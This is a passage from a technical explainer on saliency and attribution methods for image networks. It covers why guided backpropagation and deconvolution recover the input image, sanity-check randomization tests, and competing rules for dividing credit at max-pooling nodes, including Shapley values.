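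Here *x* is the image, $y_j$ is the *j*th of its *J* overlapping patches, $w_i$ is the *i*th filter, and $w_i \cdot y_j$ is the filter's response to the patch. The weight $v_{ij}$ connects that response to class *k*.

All three methods then produce a picture of the form

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j} D_j^{\top} \sum_{i} h(v_{ij})\,\tilde w_{ij},$$

where $D_j^{\top}$ puts a patch back in its place in the image and *Z* rescales the result for display. The methods differ in the other two symbols:

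| Method | $h(v_{ij})$ | $\tilde w_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $v_{ij}$ | $w_i$ if the response is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | $\max(0, v_{ij})$ | $w_i$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $\max(0, v_{ij})$ | $w_i$ if the response is positive, otherwise 0 |

So every method adds up filters at each patch. In a simple example, a patch has two pixels with values 1 and 0, and the four filters are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a class weight of 1 and once with −1. The first two filters respond positively to the patch.

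The gradient adds the filters (2, 1) and (2, −1) once each and subtracts them once each, which gives (0, 0). Deconvolution ignores the negative class weights but adds all four filters, which also gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation adds only (2, 1) and (2, −1), which sum to (4, 0), four times the patch.

The same thing happens on average with random weights. The filters that respond to a patch all point to the patch's side, and their other components cancel out, so that

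$$\mathbb E\big[w_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ denotes the average over random weights and $\lVert y_j\rVert$ the length of the patch vector. The average of $\max(0, v_{ij})$ is also $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Multiplying the two averages gives a positive multiple of the patch that does not depend on the class *k*, and with enough filters the actual sum comes close to it.

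The average of $v_{ij}$ is 0 for the gradient, and the average of $w_i$ is 0 for deconvolution. Only the random deviations from these averages remain, and rescaling makes them visible as noise.

Guided backpropagation doesn't recover the image exactly either, because the formula divides every patch by its own length. The sum reproduces the image only if all patches have the same length, which Nie and colleagues assume. In a real photograph, a dim patch would come out as strong as a bright one with the same pattern. Nie and colleagues also argue that adding layers changes the result little, because the signals that reach the first layer of a deep random network are again roughly independent and Gaussian with mean 0.

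### What max-pooling adds to deconvolution

Deconvolution fails to recover the image in this model because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch. Adding a max-pooling layer after the ReLU removes most of these filters' contributions. The values in each pool are then either positive or 0, so the switch records a position where the filter responded, unless the whole pool is 0. The switches therefore do roughly what the forward condition does in guided backpropagation, and deconvolution also begins to recover the image.

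Deconvolution still wrongly sends a signal into pooling regions where the filter did not respond and every activation is zero, and it wrongly drops every positive activation other than the maximum.

Suppose each position has an independent 50% chance of a positive response. A 2 × 2 pool then contains only zeros in 1 case out of 16, and max-pooling drops about 53% of the positions that responded. A 3 × 3 pool contains only zeros in 1 case out of 512 but drops about 78%. The true figures differ because responses at neighbouring positions are not independent in practice, but changing the pool size still reduces one error only by increasing the other, and adding filters doesn't help. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolution pictures.

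Their experiments on random networks agree with the theory. In a network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and no pooling, only guided backpropagation gave a recognizable picture of a tabby cat. Once they added max-pooling, deconvolution did too, while the gradient still gave noise. In a random VGG-16, which has max-pooling and many more layers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution reproduced fine details of the photograph.

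Small filters are also necessary, because the number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of values each filter covers. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image covers 27 values, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each neuron covers the whole image, which is 150,528 values for a 224 × 224 colour image. With 4,096 such neurons, even guided backpropagation produced noise. On a 64 × 64 image, 70,000 fully connected neurons still gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

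### What changes in a trained network

The assumption that weights are independent and Gaussian no longer holds after training. Trained filters concentrate on a few kinds of pattern, such as edges in the first layer, so some patches activate no filter and disappear from the visualization. Later layers remove more, including much of the background. Nie and colleagues therefore describe what trained networks produce as partial image recovery.

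They need a further argument to explain why the picture still doesn't depend on the class. They plotted histograms of the weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, and the two histograms were nearly identical. From this they infer that all neurons in the layer send back almost the same picture. This inference is weak because a histogram doesn't show which input each weight belongs to, so two neurons with identical histograms could respond to quite different features.

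Their experiments support the conclusion better. In one, they kept VGG-16's trained weights up to the last block of convolutional layers and randomized everything above. The guided backpropagation images looked almost the same as those from the fully trained network, even though the layers that choose the class no longer worked. But randomizing only the first convolutional layer made the image blurry.

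In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient image changed significantly, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation images barely changed.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation images still depend on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation omits some of the background in a photograph, whereas a simple edge detector marks every sharp change in brightness. The omissions come from the trained convolutional layers, not the class being explained.

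### How little the chosen neuron matters

Zeiler and Fergus introduced switches to preserve the structure of the original image, so some image detail in their pictures is intentional. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked how much the pictures reveal about the neuron itself, apart from this detail. The backward pass depends on where it starts and on the switches and ReLU masks stored during the forward pass. The masks record which ReLUs were active.

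One experiment used the stored information from a single photograph of a house and changed only the starting point, which was the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly for deep layers.

This makes the usual way of visualizing a neuron less informative than it seems. Zeiler and Fergus first searched for images that strongly excite the neuron, then ran the deconvnet on them, so the switches came from images that were already typical of the neuron. If a neuron responds to dogs, the visualization shows a dog, but it might show much the same dog for another neuron in that layer.

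Switches and ReLU masks record where filters responded but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase gives the positions of the waves' peaks, and the magnitude gives the waves' strength. If you keep an image's phases and randomize the magnitudes, you can still recognize its edges.

Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on a limited area of the input image, and the picture produced for it fades towards the border of that area. The same fading appeared with random filters, so it comes from the network's architecture and doesn't show that the neuron responds mainly to the centre.

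Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient's picture also barely depends on the neuron, whereas Nie and colleagues call the gradient very sensitive to the class. The findings may differ because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye which objects stood out, while Nie and colleagues measured distances that also reflect changes in individual pixels. The gradient could highlight the same object for every class and still assign different values to that object's pixels.

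### Randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that apply to any explanation method. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and checks whether the pictures change. The main version randomizes the weights step by step, from the output downwards, until no trained weights are left. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained.

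The other test compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on randomly shuffled labels. The second network memorized more than 95% of its training set but did no better than chance on new images. A method that gives the same pictures for both networks can't be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

The measures used to compare pictures included rank correlation (how similarly two pictures order their pixels) and structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. A check comparing gradient pictures with random noise on 50 images found an average similarity within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

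Randomizing the weights changed the gradient images but did not change the guided backpropagation images in any network or at any stage. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation image was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network.

When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation images changed visibly but still had positive values over most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone who saw only such an image might find it plausible. They compare the method to an edge detector, which can also produce convincing images but uses neither a model nor training data.

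*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept guided backpropagation images identical when early layers were randomized. This is consistent with the blurry images that Nie and colleagues got by randomizing the first layer. The claim that guided backpropagation ignores all of a network's weights is therefore unreliable.

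Sixt and colleagues repeated the test on 200 images, and randomizing VGG-16's last layer still did not change the pictures that guided backpropagation produced. This supports the narrower claim that the method ignores the later layers.

They also replaced the signal at the final layer with two unrelated random signals and followed both backwards. For most methods that change the gradient's rules, including deconvolution and guided backpropagation, the two signals came to point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical directions). For these methods, the pictures explaining the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

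Sixt and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that missing switches and ReLU masks cause this insensitivity to class. Nie and colleagues' theory supports their view for deconvolution, since adding switches made its pictures more like the image but no more specific to the class.

### What the tests prove

A randomization test can show that an explanation method is flawed, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is good. Sixt and colleagues cite a different test, which removes the pixels a method ranks highest and retrains the network without them. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both did worse on this test than a random ranking, although Integrated Gradients does not have the convergence problem.

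The result also depends on how one measures similarity. With gradient times input, Adebayo and colleagues could still recognize a bird after randomizing several blocks of the network, because multiplying by the input makes the input visible in the image. But the rank correlation had fallen to about zero almost immediately, because the credits' signs had changed. When they ignored the signs, the correlation remained substantial.

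When randomizing a network's weights changes an explanation, the change doesn't have to reflect lost knowledge, either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the rules for computing gradients are sensitive to random weights. It suggests that randomization may make the network's function less smooth and so add noise to its gradients.

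*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a more direct challenge, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, a method may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. The study therefore used images with several objects and trained separate networks to classify different ones, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its pictures differed visibly from those for a random network. The gradient also passed, so the study found no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

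This shows that guided backpropagation images can reflect what a network was trained to do. It is consistent with the finding that they don't depend on the class, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared neurons within one network, whereas this study compared separately trained networks, whose convolutional filters also differed.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend the pictures by reinterpreting them. They extend the recovery theory to some LRP rules and relax its assumption of Gaussian weights, arguing that the filters need only be equally likely to point in every direction. On this account, the picture shows the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. Random weights in the later layers let the same information through, so the picture should be insensitive to them.

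Zheng, Sang and Xu tested this by deleting weights instead of randomizing them. In one fully connected layer, for example, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs. The pictures lost much of their content, which they take as evidence that the methods are not inherently insensitive to later layers. But randomization is the better test of whether a picture depends on what those layers learned, because it replaces the learned weights and keeps the paths that carry the signal, whereas deletion removes both.

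Zheng, Sang and Xu also tested an explanation by Binder and colleagues, who had argued that randomizing from the top preserves the large activations and therefore the main contributions to the picture. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of activations in a layer or the smallest 10% of the positive ones. For high layers, the pictures were the same, so large activations can't be the whole explanation.

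### Uses that remain

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation can still show which parts of an image reach a unit after the network's filtering. If several images excite the same unit, one can compare the pictures made from them and look for a common pattern, as Zeiler and Fergus did with the grass. But because the switches tie each picture to its image, the method "does *not* directly visualize learned features", as Springenberg and colleagues put it. It is sensible to make the same pictures for a few other units in the layer, and to attribute a pattern to the unit only if the other units' pictures lack it.

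There is better evidence that the pictures help find the main object in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave them to a standard program that separates an object from its background, and tested the resulting outlines on 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The score is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines, divided by the area inside either. The scores are for AlexNet, an early image network, and VGG-16.

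| Source of the picture | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Guided rule (DeSaliNet) | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Deconvolution | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Blurred spot in the centre, no network | 46.3% | 46.3% |

Guided backpropagation did about as well as the gradient, even though its images look much sharper. Deconvolution was barely better than the blurred spot. More than half of the object categories were not in the networks' training data, so the networks seem to have learned what objects look like in general. For this task, it doesn't matter that the image is the same for every class.

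Zheng, Sang and Xu propose another use, feeding the guided backpropagation image back into the network as a new input. They then measure how much the evidence for the decision changes, where the evidence is the last layer's inputs multiplied by its weights. On CIFAR-10, with a network that was 92.47% accurate, the evidence stayed similar for one group of images and changed a great deal for the other. The network made more mistakes on the second group.

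That could help flag doubtful classifications, but it is weaker support for their claim that the picture contains the information behind the decision. Guided backpropagation largely redraws the object's outlines, and a network may simply be more reliable on images whose objects it can recognize from their outlines alone.

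## Sharing credit among all inputs in the pool

In the pool of 5, 4 and 0, winner-take-all gives the 4 no credit, even though the output would still be 4 without the 5. Several other rules give the 4 some credit. Each rule splits the credit that arrives at the max node into shares that add up to 1, so all of them satisfy conservation.

### Four rules and their limits

The table shows the result of each rule when a credit of 5 arrives at the node. The pool has *n* inputs.

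| Rule | Share of input *i* | Credits for 5, 4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1 for the winner, otherwise 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Equal | $1/n$ | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 |
| Proportional | $x_i / \sum_k x_k$ | 2.78, 2.22, 0 |
| *p*-norm, *p* = 2 | $x_i^{\,p} / \sum_k x_k^{\,p}$ | 3.05, 1.95, 0 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | $e^{\beta x_i} / \sum_k e^{\beta x_k}$ | 3.64, 1.34, 0.02 |

The softmax rule takes an exponential of each input and shares credit in proportion to the results. Here the exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 1, so the largest input receives 148.4/204 = 73% of the credit. The constant β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the rule favours larger inputs.

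The *p*-norm shares, which Bach and colleagues use for generalized means, approach winner-take-all as *p* grows, and softmax shares do so as β grows. At *p* = 1 the *p*-norm shares are the proportional shares, and as *p* falls towards 0 they approach an equal split among the positive inputs. At β = 0 the softmax shares are equal for all inputs, including the 0. Proportional and equal sharing have no parameter to adjust. Proportional sharing gives the winner everything only if the other inputs are all 0, and equal sharing never does so in a pool of two or more.

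The *p*-norm and softmax rules respond differently when the inputs are scaled or shifted. Multiplying every input by ten (to 50, 40 and 0) leaves the *p*-norm shares unchanged but raises the winner's softmax share at β = 1 from 73% to 99.995%. Adding 100 to every original input leaves the softmax shares unchanged but makes the proportional shares 34%, 34% and 32%. Softmax sharing therefore needs a β that suits the size of the activations, and proportional sharing needs an activation of zero to mean that the feature is absent.

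### Deriving the proportional rule

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived the proportional rule from a standard approximation in calculus. Taylor decomposition explains a function's value by comparing the input with a root point, a similar input at which the function is 0. Each input's credit is the slope at the root point multiplied by the input's distance from it:

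$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

Finding a good root point for a whole network is difficult, so deep Taylor decomposition applies the formula to one neuron at a time. For a node that sums its inputs, every slope is 1. If the inputs come from ReLUs, they can't be negative, so the sum is 0 only when all of them are 0. With this all-zero point as the root point, each input receives its own value as credit.

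To cover other kinds of pooling, Montavon and colleagues describe the node by a *p*-norm, which gives the sum when *p* = 1 and the maximum in the limit of large *p*. They write the node's credit as a product of three factors:

$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big)\cdot c_k \cdot d_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{\lVert x\rVert_p}{\lVert x\rVert_1}.$$

The pooling ratio $c_k$ is the node's output divided by the sum of its inputs, which is 5/9 for the pool of 5, 4 and 0. The factor $d_k$ depends mainly on the credit in higher layers. If $c_k$ and $d_k$ are both constant, the node is a rescaled sum, so each input receives credit in proportion to its value. Like the credit one layer up, this credit is an activation times a near-constant factor, so the procedure can continue down to the pixels.

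The weak step is treating the pooling ratio as constant. Montavon and colleagues point out that the ratio doesn't change if the inputs trade places or all grow by the same factor, but it does change if only one input grows. Raising the 4 to 4.5 raises the sum to 9.5 and lowers the ratio from 0.556 to 0.526, so their product, the output, stays at 5. A constant ratio would turn the max into a rescaled sum, and the output would rise to 5.28. Including the change in the ratio gives slopes of 1, 0 and 0, which is winner-take-all. The derivation is exact for sum-pooling, but for max-pooling it ignores the change in the ratio, which is what makes credit hard to divide.

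Because of the same assumption, the deep Taylor rule gives 56% of the credit to the 5 and 44% to the 4 for every *p*, whereas the shares that Bach and colleagues use change with *p*.

The 2015 paper also offers a version without the constant ratio. It trains a small additional model, a sum of ReLUs, to predict a node's credit from the activations below, and then divides that sum into its terms. Its heatmaps were similar in quality, but this version needs extra training and conserves credit only as accurately as the model predicts it.

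### Deriving softmax shares

In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) arrived at softmax shares while explaining k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the cluster with the nearest centre. They rewrote a trained clustering model as a neural network. For each competing cluster, one layer computes the point's squared distance to that cluster's centre minus its squared distance to the assigned cluster's centre. The next layer takes a soft minimum of these differences, because a point belongs to a cluster only if every other centre is farther away.

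The corresponding soft maximum is

$$\max\nolimits^{\beta}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_k e^{\beta x_k}.$$

For inputs 5, 4 and 0 with β = 1, the log-sum-exp approximation (1/β) log Σ exp(βxᵢ) equals 5.32, slightly more than the true maximum of 5. Larger values of β bring it closer to 5.

A second paper, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, states the root point explicitly for the soft minimum. The same steps work for the soft maximum:

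1. Subtract the node's output from every input. The pool becomes −0.32, −1.32 and −5.32, whose soft maximum is 0.
2. Find the slopes at this point. They are the softmax weights, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and they are the same at the original inputs because subtracting a constant doesn't affect them.
3. Multiply each slope by the distance from the root point, which is 5.32 for every input.

The credits are 3.87, 1.42 and 0.03, which add up to 5.32. This calculation is exact because the soft maximum changes at a constant rate when all its inputs rise or fall together. However, the root point contains negative numbers, which a ReLU cannot produce. The clustering network's pools can receive negative numbers because their inputs are plain weighted sums.

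For an ordinary max, the same steps subtract 5 from every input and give slopes of 1, 0 and 0 and credits of 5, 0 and 0. So the derivation supports softmax shares only if the network computes a soft maximum. Anyone who uses them for ordinary max-pooling is explaining a smoother function than the network computed, and has to choose β without a basis in the network, which has no such parameter. Kauffmann and colleagues had a basis for choosing β because it is part of their model. They set it so that the highest cluster probability averaged 0.9, or 0.8 for the simplest model.

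In their experiments, the credit given to the losing inputs carried useful information. For an image of a handwritten 0, they separated the credit that passed through each competing digit. The part from the competitor 1 showed a vertical bar that distinguishes the 0 from a 1, and the part from the 3 showed a stroke at the top. Winner-take-all would have kept only the part from the nearest competitor.

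In the anomaly detection paper, one of the models, kernel density estimation, scores an image by a soft minimum over its squared distances to all the training images. These distances tend to be similar in data with many dimensions, so the soft minimum behaves much like an average. Kauffmann and colleagues show that the score then approximates the squared distance to the mean training image. When the anomaly was a dotted line across a digit, the heatmap therefore highlighted the entire digit as well as the line. Spreading the credit was correct here because the model's score depended on all those training images.

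### Averaging over noisy copies

Another way to share credit is to keep the gradient's winner-take-all rule but apply it to many slightly different inputs. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) describes SmoothGrad as sampling random points around the input and averaging their gradients.

Suppose independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each value in the pool of 5, 4 and 0. In each copy, the gradient is 1 for the winner of that copy and 0 for the other inputs. The average gradient of an input is therefore its probability of winning. The difference between the first two inputs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the 5 stays ahead of the 4 with probability

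$$\Phi\big(1/\sqrt2\big) \approx 0.76,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 4 wins in about 24% of copies and the 0 in about 3 in 100,000. Using these probabilities as shares gives credits of 3.80, 1.20 and 0.00. Multiplying the average gradient by the original inputs, as gradient times input would, gives 3.80, 0.96 and 0. These credits add up to only 4.76, so this version violates conservation.

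With a different kind of noise, the winning probabilities are exactly the softmax weights. Gumbel noise falls below a value *t* with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Writing *S* for the sum of the exponentials $e^{x_k}$, the probability that input *i* wins is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{x_i - t}\,\exp\!\big(-S e^{-t}\big)\,dt \;=\; \frac{e^{x_i}}{S}.$$

The expression inside the integral is the probability density for input *i* landing at *t* while every other input lands below *t*. For inputs of 5, 4 and 0, the probabilities of being the largest are 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. Dividing the noise by β gives the softmax weights for that β. Softmax shares for an ordinary max can therefore be interpreted as how often each input would be the largest if the activations were uncertain by a stated amount.

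With either kind of noise, the shares move from winner-take-all toward equal sharing as the noise increases. If several inputs tie exactly for the maximum, even a tiny amount of independent noise gives them equal shares.

But SmoothGrad adds noise to the network's input, not to the values in a pool. Neighbouring activations depend on many of the same pixels, so their noise is correlated. If all the inputs of a pool rise and fall together, the winner never changes and the runner-up gets no credit. The 76% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the shares in a real network. SmoothGrad also needs a forward and a backward pass for each noisy copy of the input.

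### Negative inputs, zeros and large pools

Proportional sharing works only if no input is negative. In a pool of 5, −4 and 0, the inputs sum to 1, so the rule gives credits of 25, −20 and 0. In a pool of 5 and −6, it gives the winner −25 and the loser 30. In a pool of 5 and −5, the sum is 0, so the shares are undefined. If every input is negative, as in a pool of −1, −2 and −5, the winner gets the smallest share, one eighth. These cases can't occur directly after a ReLU, but they can if the network pools before applying the ReLU.

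The *p*-norm rule with *p* = 2 avoids negative shares by squaring the inputs, but in a pool of 5 and −6, it gives more credit to the −6. Adding a constant to make every input positive doesn't solve the problem, because the shares then depend on the constant. For example, adding 1 to each input in a pool of 5, 4 and 0 changes the proportional shares from 56%, 44% and 0% to 50%, 42% and 8%. Softmax and noise-based shares depend only on the differences between inputs, so negative inputs cause no problem.

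Equal sharing gives an input of 0 a credit of 1.67, even though replacing it with a neutral value of 0 changes nothing, whichever other inputs are present. In deep Taylor decomposition, credit is an activation times a factor, so an inactive neuron should receive none. Giving it credit also causes a problem in the layer below, because a neuron that output 0 has no positive value to divide among its own inputs.

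Softmax sharing gives the 0 in the pool of four only 0.02, but such small amounts can add up to most of the credit in a large pool. The text network of Arras and colleagues takes the maximum over up to 399 positions. Suppose one position has a value of 5, one has 4 and the other 397 are 0. At β = 1, the zeros together receive 66% of the credit and the winner only 25%. Proportional sharing gives zeros no credit, but weak positive values can still add up. If the 397 positions have values of 0.1 instead, they together receive 82% under proportional sharing and 9% under the *p*-norm rule with *p* = 2.

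All these rules give credit to inputs that don't affect the output locally. The 4 receives 2.22 under proportional sharing, although changing it slightly or even removing it leaves the output at 5. Raising it to 4.5 lowers the winner's credit from 2.78 to 2.63, even though neither the winner nor the output has changed. The credits therefore can't be read as slopes or as the effects of removing single inputs. Crediting the 4 may still be reasonable when dividing up the output, because the 4 is redundant evidence. But none of the formulas measures how well the 4 could replace the 5, so the size of its share needs a separate justification. Shapley values, which are based on the effects of removing inputs, divide the same pool differently.

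Sharing does usually satisfy explanation continuity, since near-ties produce near-equal credits. Proportional sharing is an exception where the inputs sum to 0.

### Experiments on the pooling rule

Few comparisons change only the pooling rule. The closest example comes from Kim and colleagues, who developed RectGrad to remove noise from gradient heatmaps. RectGrad lets a signal through a ReLU only if the signal multiplied by the activation exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold in each layer so that a fixed percentage of these products falls below it. With a threshold of 0, the method equals guided backpropagation times input, apart from a final step that removes negative values.

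RectGrad's heatmaps tend to look rough because each unit either passes the threshold or doesn't. Kim and colleagues therefore added a variant that shares the signal at max-pooling layers in proportion to the activations, and report that it makes the heatmaps smoother.

They tested both versions on a small network with two max-pooling layers, trained on CIFAR-10 images after covering the upper left corner of every training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. Its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for the network trained on ordinary images. Since the patch was the same for every class, a good explanation should give it almost no credit. The proportional variant gave it the least. The standard version and DeepLIFT, which measures credit against a reference input, were similarly good, while the other methods gave the patch considerably more credit.

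This result favours proportional sharing, but only weakly. The score was the total absolute credit in the patch, not the patch's share of all credit, so a method could also do well by producing smaller credits everywhere. The proportional variant tends to do this because RectGrad passes back gradients instead of credits. For a pool with inputs 5, 4 and 0 and an incoming signal of 1, the variant sends back 0.56, 0.44 and 0. Multiplying these by the activations gives 2.78, 1.78 and 0, a total of 4.56, whereas winner-take-all gives 5. With the same signal, the variant's total never exceeds the largest input, and it is smaller whenever the positive inputs differ.

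Kim and colleagues also retrained the network after removing the pixels that each method ranked highest, and after keeping only those pixels. Standard RectGrad did better on both tests than six other methods and a random ranking. They report no result for the proportional variant, so whether sharing helps this method identify important pixels remains untested.

Other experiments compare whole methods. The quantitative tests of deep Taylor decomposition used networks with sum-pooling, where the proportional rule credits each input with its own term of the sum. Montavon and colleagues also applied the rule to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two ImageNet classifiers, without retraining them. The heatmaps covered whole objects and marked both frogs in one picture, whereas squared gradients put most of the credit on a few pixels. But this comparison was by eye, and the two methods also treat weighted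 sums differently.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested their cluster explanations by removing pixels in order of credit. The evidence for the cluster fell faster with their method's ranking than with rankings from squared gradients or gradient times input. This result can't show that softmax shares are better than winner-take-all, because the gradient of a soft minimum already contains the same weights. Two methods that used an optimized reference point did even better, although the test favoured them by replacing pixels with values from that point.

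*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of the positive credit for VGG-16 falls inside a box around the object. It compares LRP that uses one rule throughout the network with composite LRP, which uses different rules in different parts. Some composite versions also divide credit equally in the first layer, which the paper calls the flat rule. The parameter α sets the weight of positive terms in the convolutional layers. The second column gives results for CaffeNet on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often show several objects.

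| Method | VGG-16, ImageNet | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit over the image | 54.7% | 32.2% |
| Basic LRP rule in every layer | 63.2% | 48.0% |
| Composite, α = 1 | 69.0% | 53.9% |
| Composite, α = 1, flat first layer | 69.0% | 53.5% |
| Composite, α = 2 | 69.3% | 50.4% |
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 71.4% | 53.2% |

This is a controlled test of equal sharing, but in a convolutional layer. Equal sharing helped by two to three percentage points when α was 2 and made almost no difference when α was 1. Kohlbrenner and colleagues never varied the pooling rule alone. In one illustration, they used the flat rule in all convolutional and pooling layers and got only a coarse map of where the object was, as expected, because equal sharing in every layer ignores which pixels the filters responded to.

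A box score may not be sensitive enough to compare pooling rules in a network like VGG-16, which uses 2 × 2 pools. Moving credit to a neighbouring position shifts it by 1 pixel at the first pooling layer and by 16 pixels at the last, which often leaves it inside the same box. The choice of rule should matter much more in networks that pool over a whole text or point cloud, where the second-largest value can come from anywhere in the input.

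### Defaults in papers and software

Montavon and colleagues recommended proportional sharing in 2017, but winner-take-all remained in use. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which used LRP to find classifiers relying on accidental cues, redirects all the credit to the highest activation in each pool. Montavon and Müller, who helped derive the proportional rule, co-wrote the study. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions special rules for min- and max-pooling but includes neither proportional sharing nor winner-take-all in its basic LRP procedure.

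Programs that use a neural network library's built-in gradient for max-pooling normally assign credit by winner-take-all too. To share credit proportionally in TensorFlow, Kim and colleagues had to register their own backward function for max-pooling.

Their function uses the gradient of average-pooling. It divides the incoming signal by the pool's average, sends the result through the average-pooling gradient and multiplies by the inputs. For a signal of 5 and a pool of 5, 4 and 0, the average is 3, so each position receives 5/3 · 1/3 = 0.56, and the products are 2.78, 2.22 and 0. Without the division and multiplication, the average-pooling gradient would send 1.67 to each position. A program described as treating max-pooling as average-pooling in the backward pass may therefore share the signal either in proportion to the inputs or equally.

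## Measuring credit against a reference input

None of the sharing formulas measures how a runner-up would affect the output if the winner were absent. Another group of methods runs the network on both the actual input and a neutral reference input, then divides the difference between the two outputs among the individual inputs. Each input gets credit for how the output changes when that input moves from its reference value to its actual value.

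### The Shapley division of a max

Suppose the inputs to a max pool are 5, 4 and 0, and their reference values are all 0. The max then rises from 0 to 5, and we divide this rise at the input values. Either the 5 or the 4 alone could have raised the max from 0 to 4, so each gets half the credit for that part, which is 2. Only the 5 could have raised it from 4 to 5, so it gets the remaining 1. The credits are 3, 2 and 0.

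For non-negative inputs sorted so that $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge \dots \ge x_n$, with $x_{n+1} = 0$, the general formula is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \frac{x_j - x_{j+1}}{j}.$$

Each term is the height of a slice divided by the number of inputs that reach it.

These credits are the Shapley values of the max. To compute a Shapley value, switch the inputs from reference to actual value one at a time, note how much the output changes when each input's turn comes, and average over all possible orders. An equivalent formula, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use, groups the orders by the set *S* of inputs that come before input *i*:

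$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. When *i* is the 5, *S* can be empty, contain only the 4, contain only the 0, or contain both. These cases have shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and changing the 5 from its reference value to its actual value raises the output by 5, 1, 5 and 1, respectively. The average of these increases, weighted by the shares, is 3.

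The slices give the same answer because the output rises through a slice when the first input tall enough to reach it switches on. If *k* inputs are tall enough, each switches on before the others in 1/*k* of the orders, so each gets 1/*k* of the slice's credit.

Economists know this division from the problem of sharing a runway's cost among aircraft of different sizes, which Littlechild and Owen studied in 1973. The runway has to be long enough for the largest aircraft. The aircraft that need each stretch split its cost equally, so only the larger ones pay for the extra length. If three aircraft would need runways costing 5, 4 and 0 by themselves, they pay 3, 2 and 0. Littlechild and Owen showed that these charges are the Shapley values.

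### Max SHAP and its cost

Applying the general formula directly means running the max on every possible set of inputs, and *n* inputs have 2ⁿ sets. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, Max SHAP, avoids this by sorting the inputs and working out how likely each one is to raise the maximum above each of the others. (SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations.)

With a reference of 0, the calculation for input *k* goes as follows. In a fraction 1/*n* of the orders, *k* comes first and raises the output by $x_k$. Otherwise some input is already the maximum when *k* arrives. If that input is a smaller one, *j*, the output rises by $x_k - x_j$. This happens when *j* comes first and *k* second among the *j* largest inputs, which has probability 1/(*j*(*j* − 1)). Adding up the cases gives

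$$\phi_k = \frac{x_k}{n} + \sum_{j>k} \frac{x_k - x_j}{j\,(j-1)}.$$

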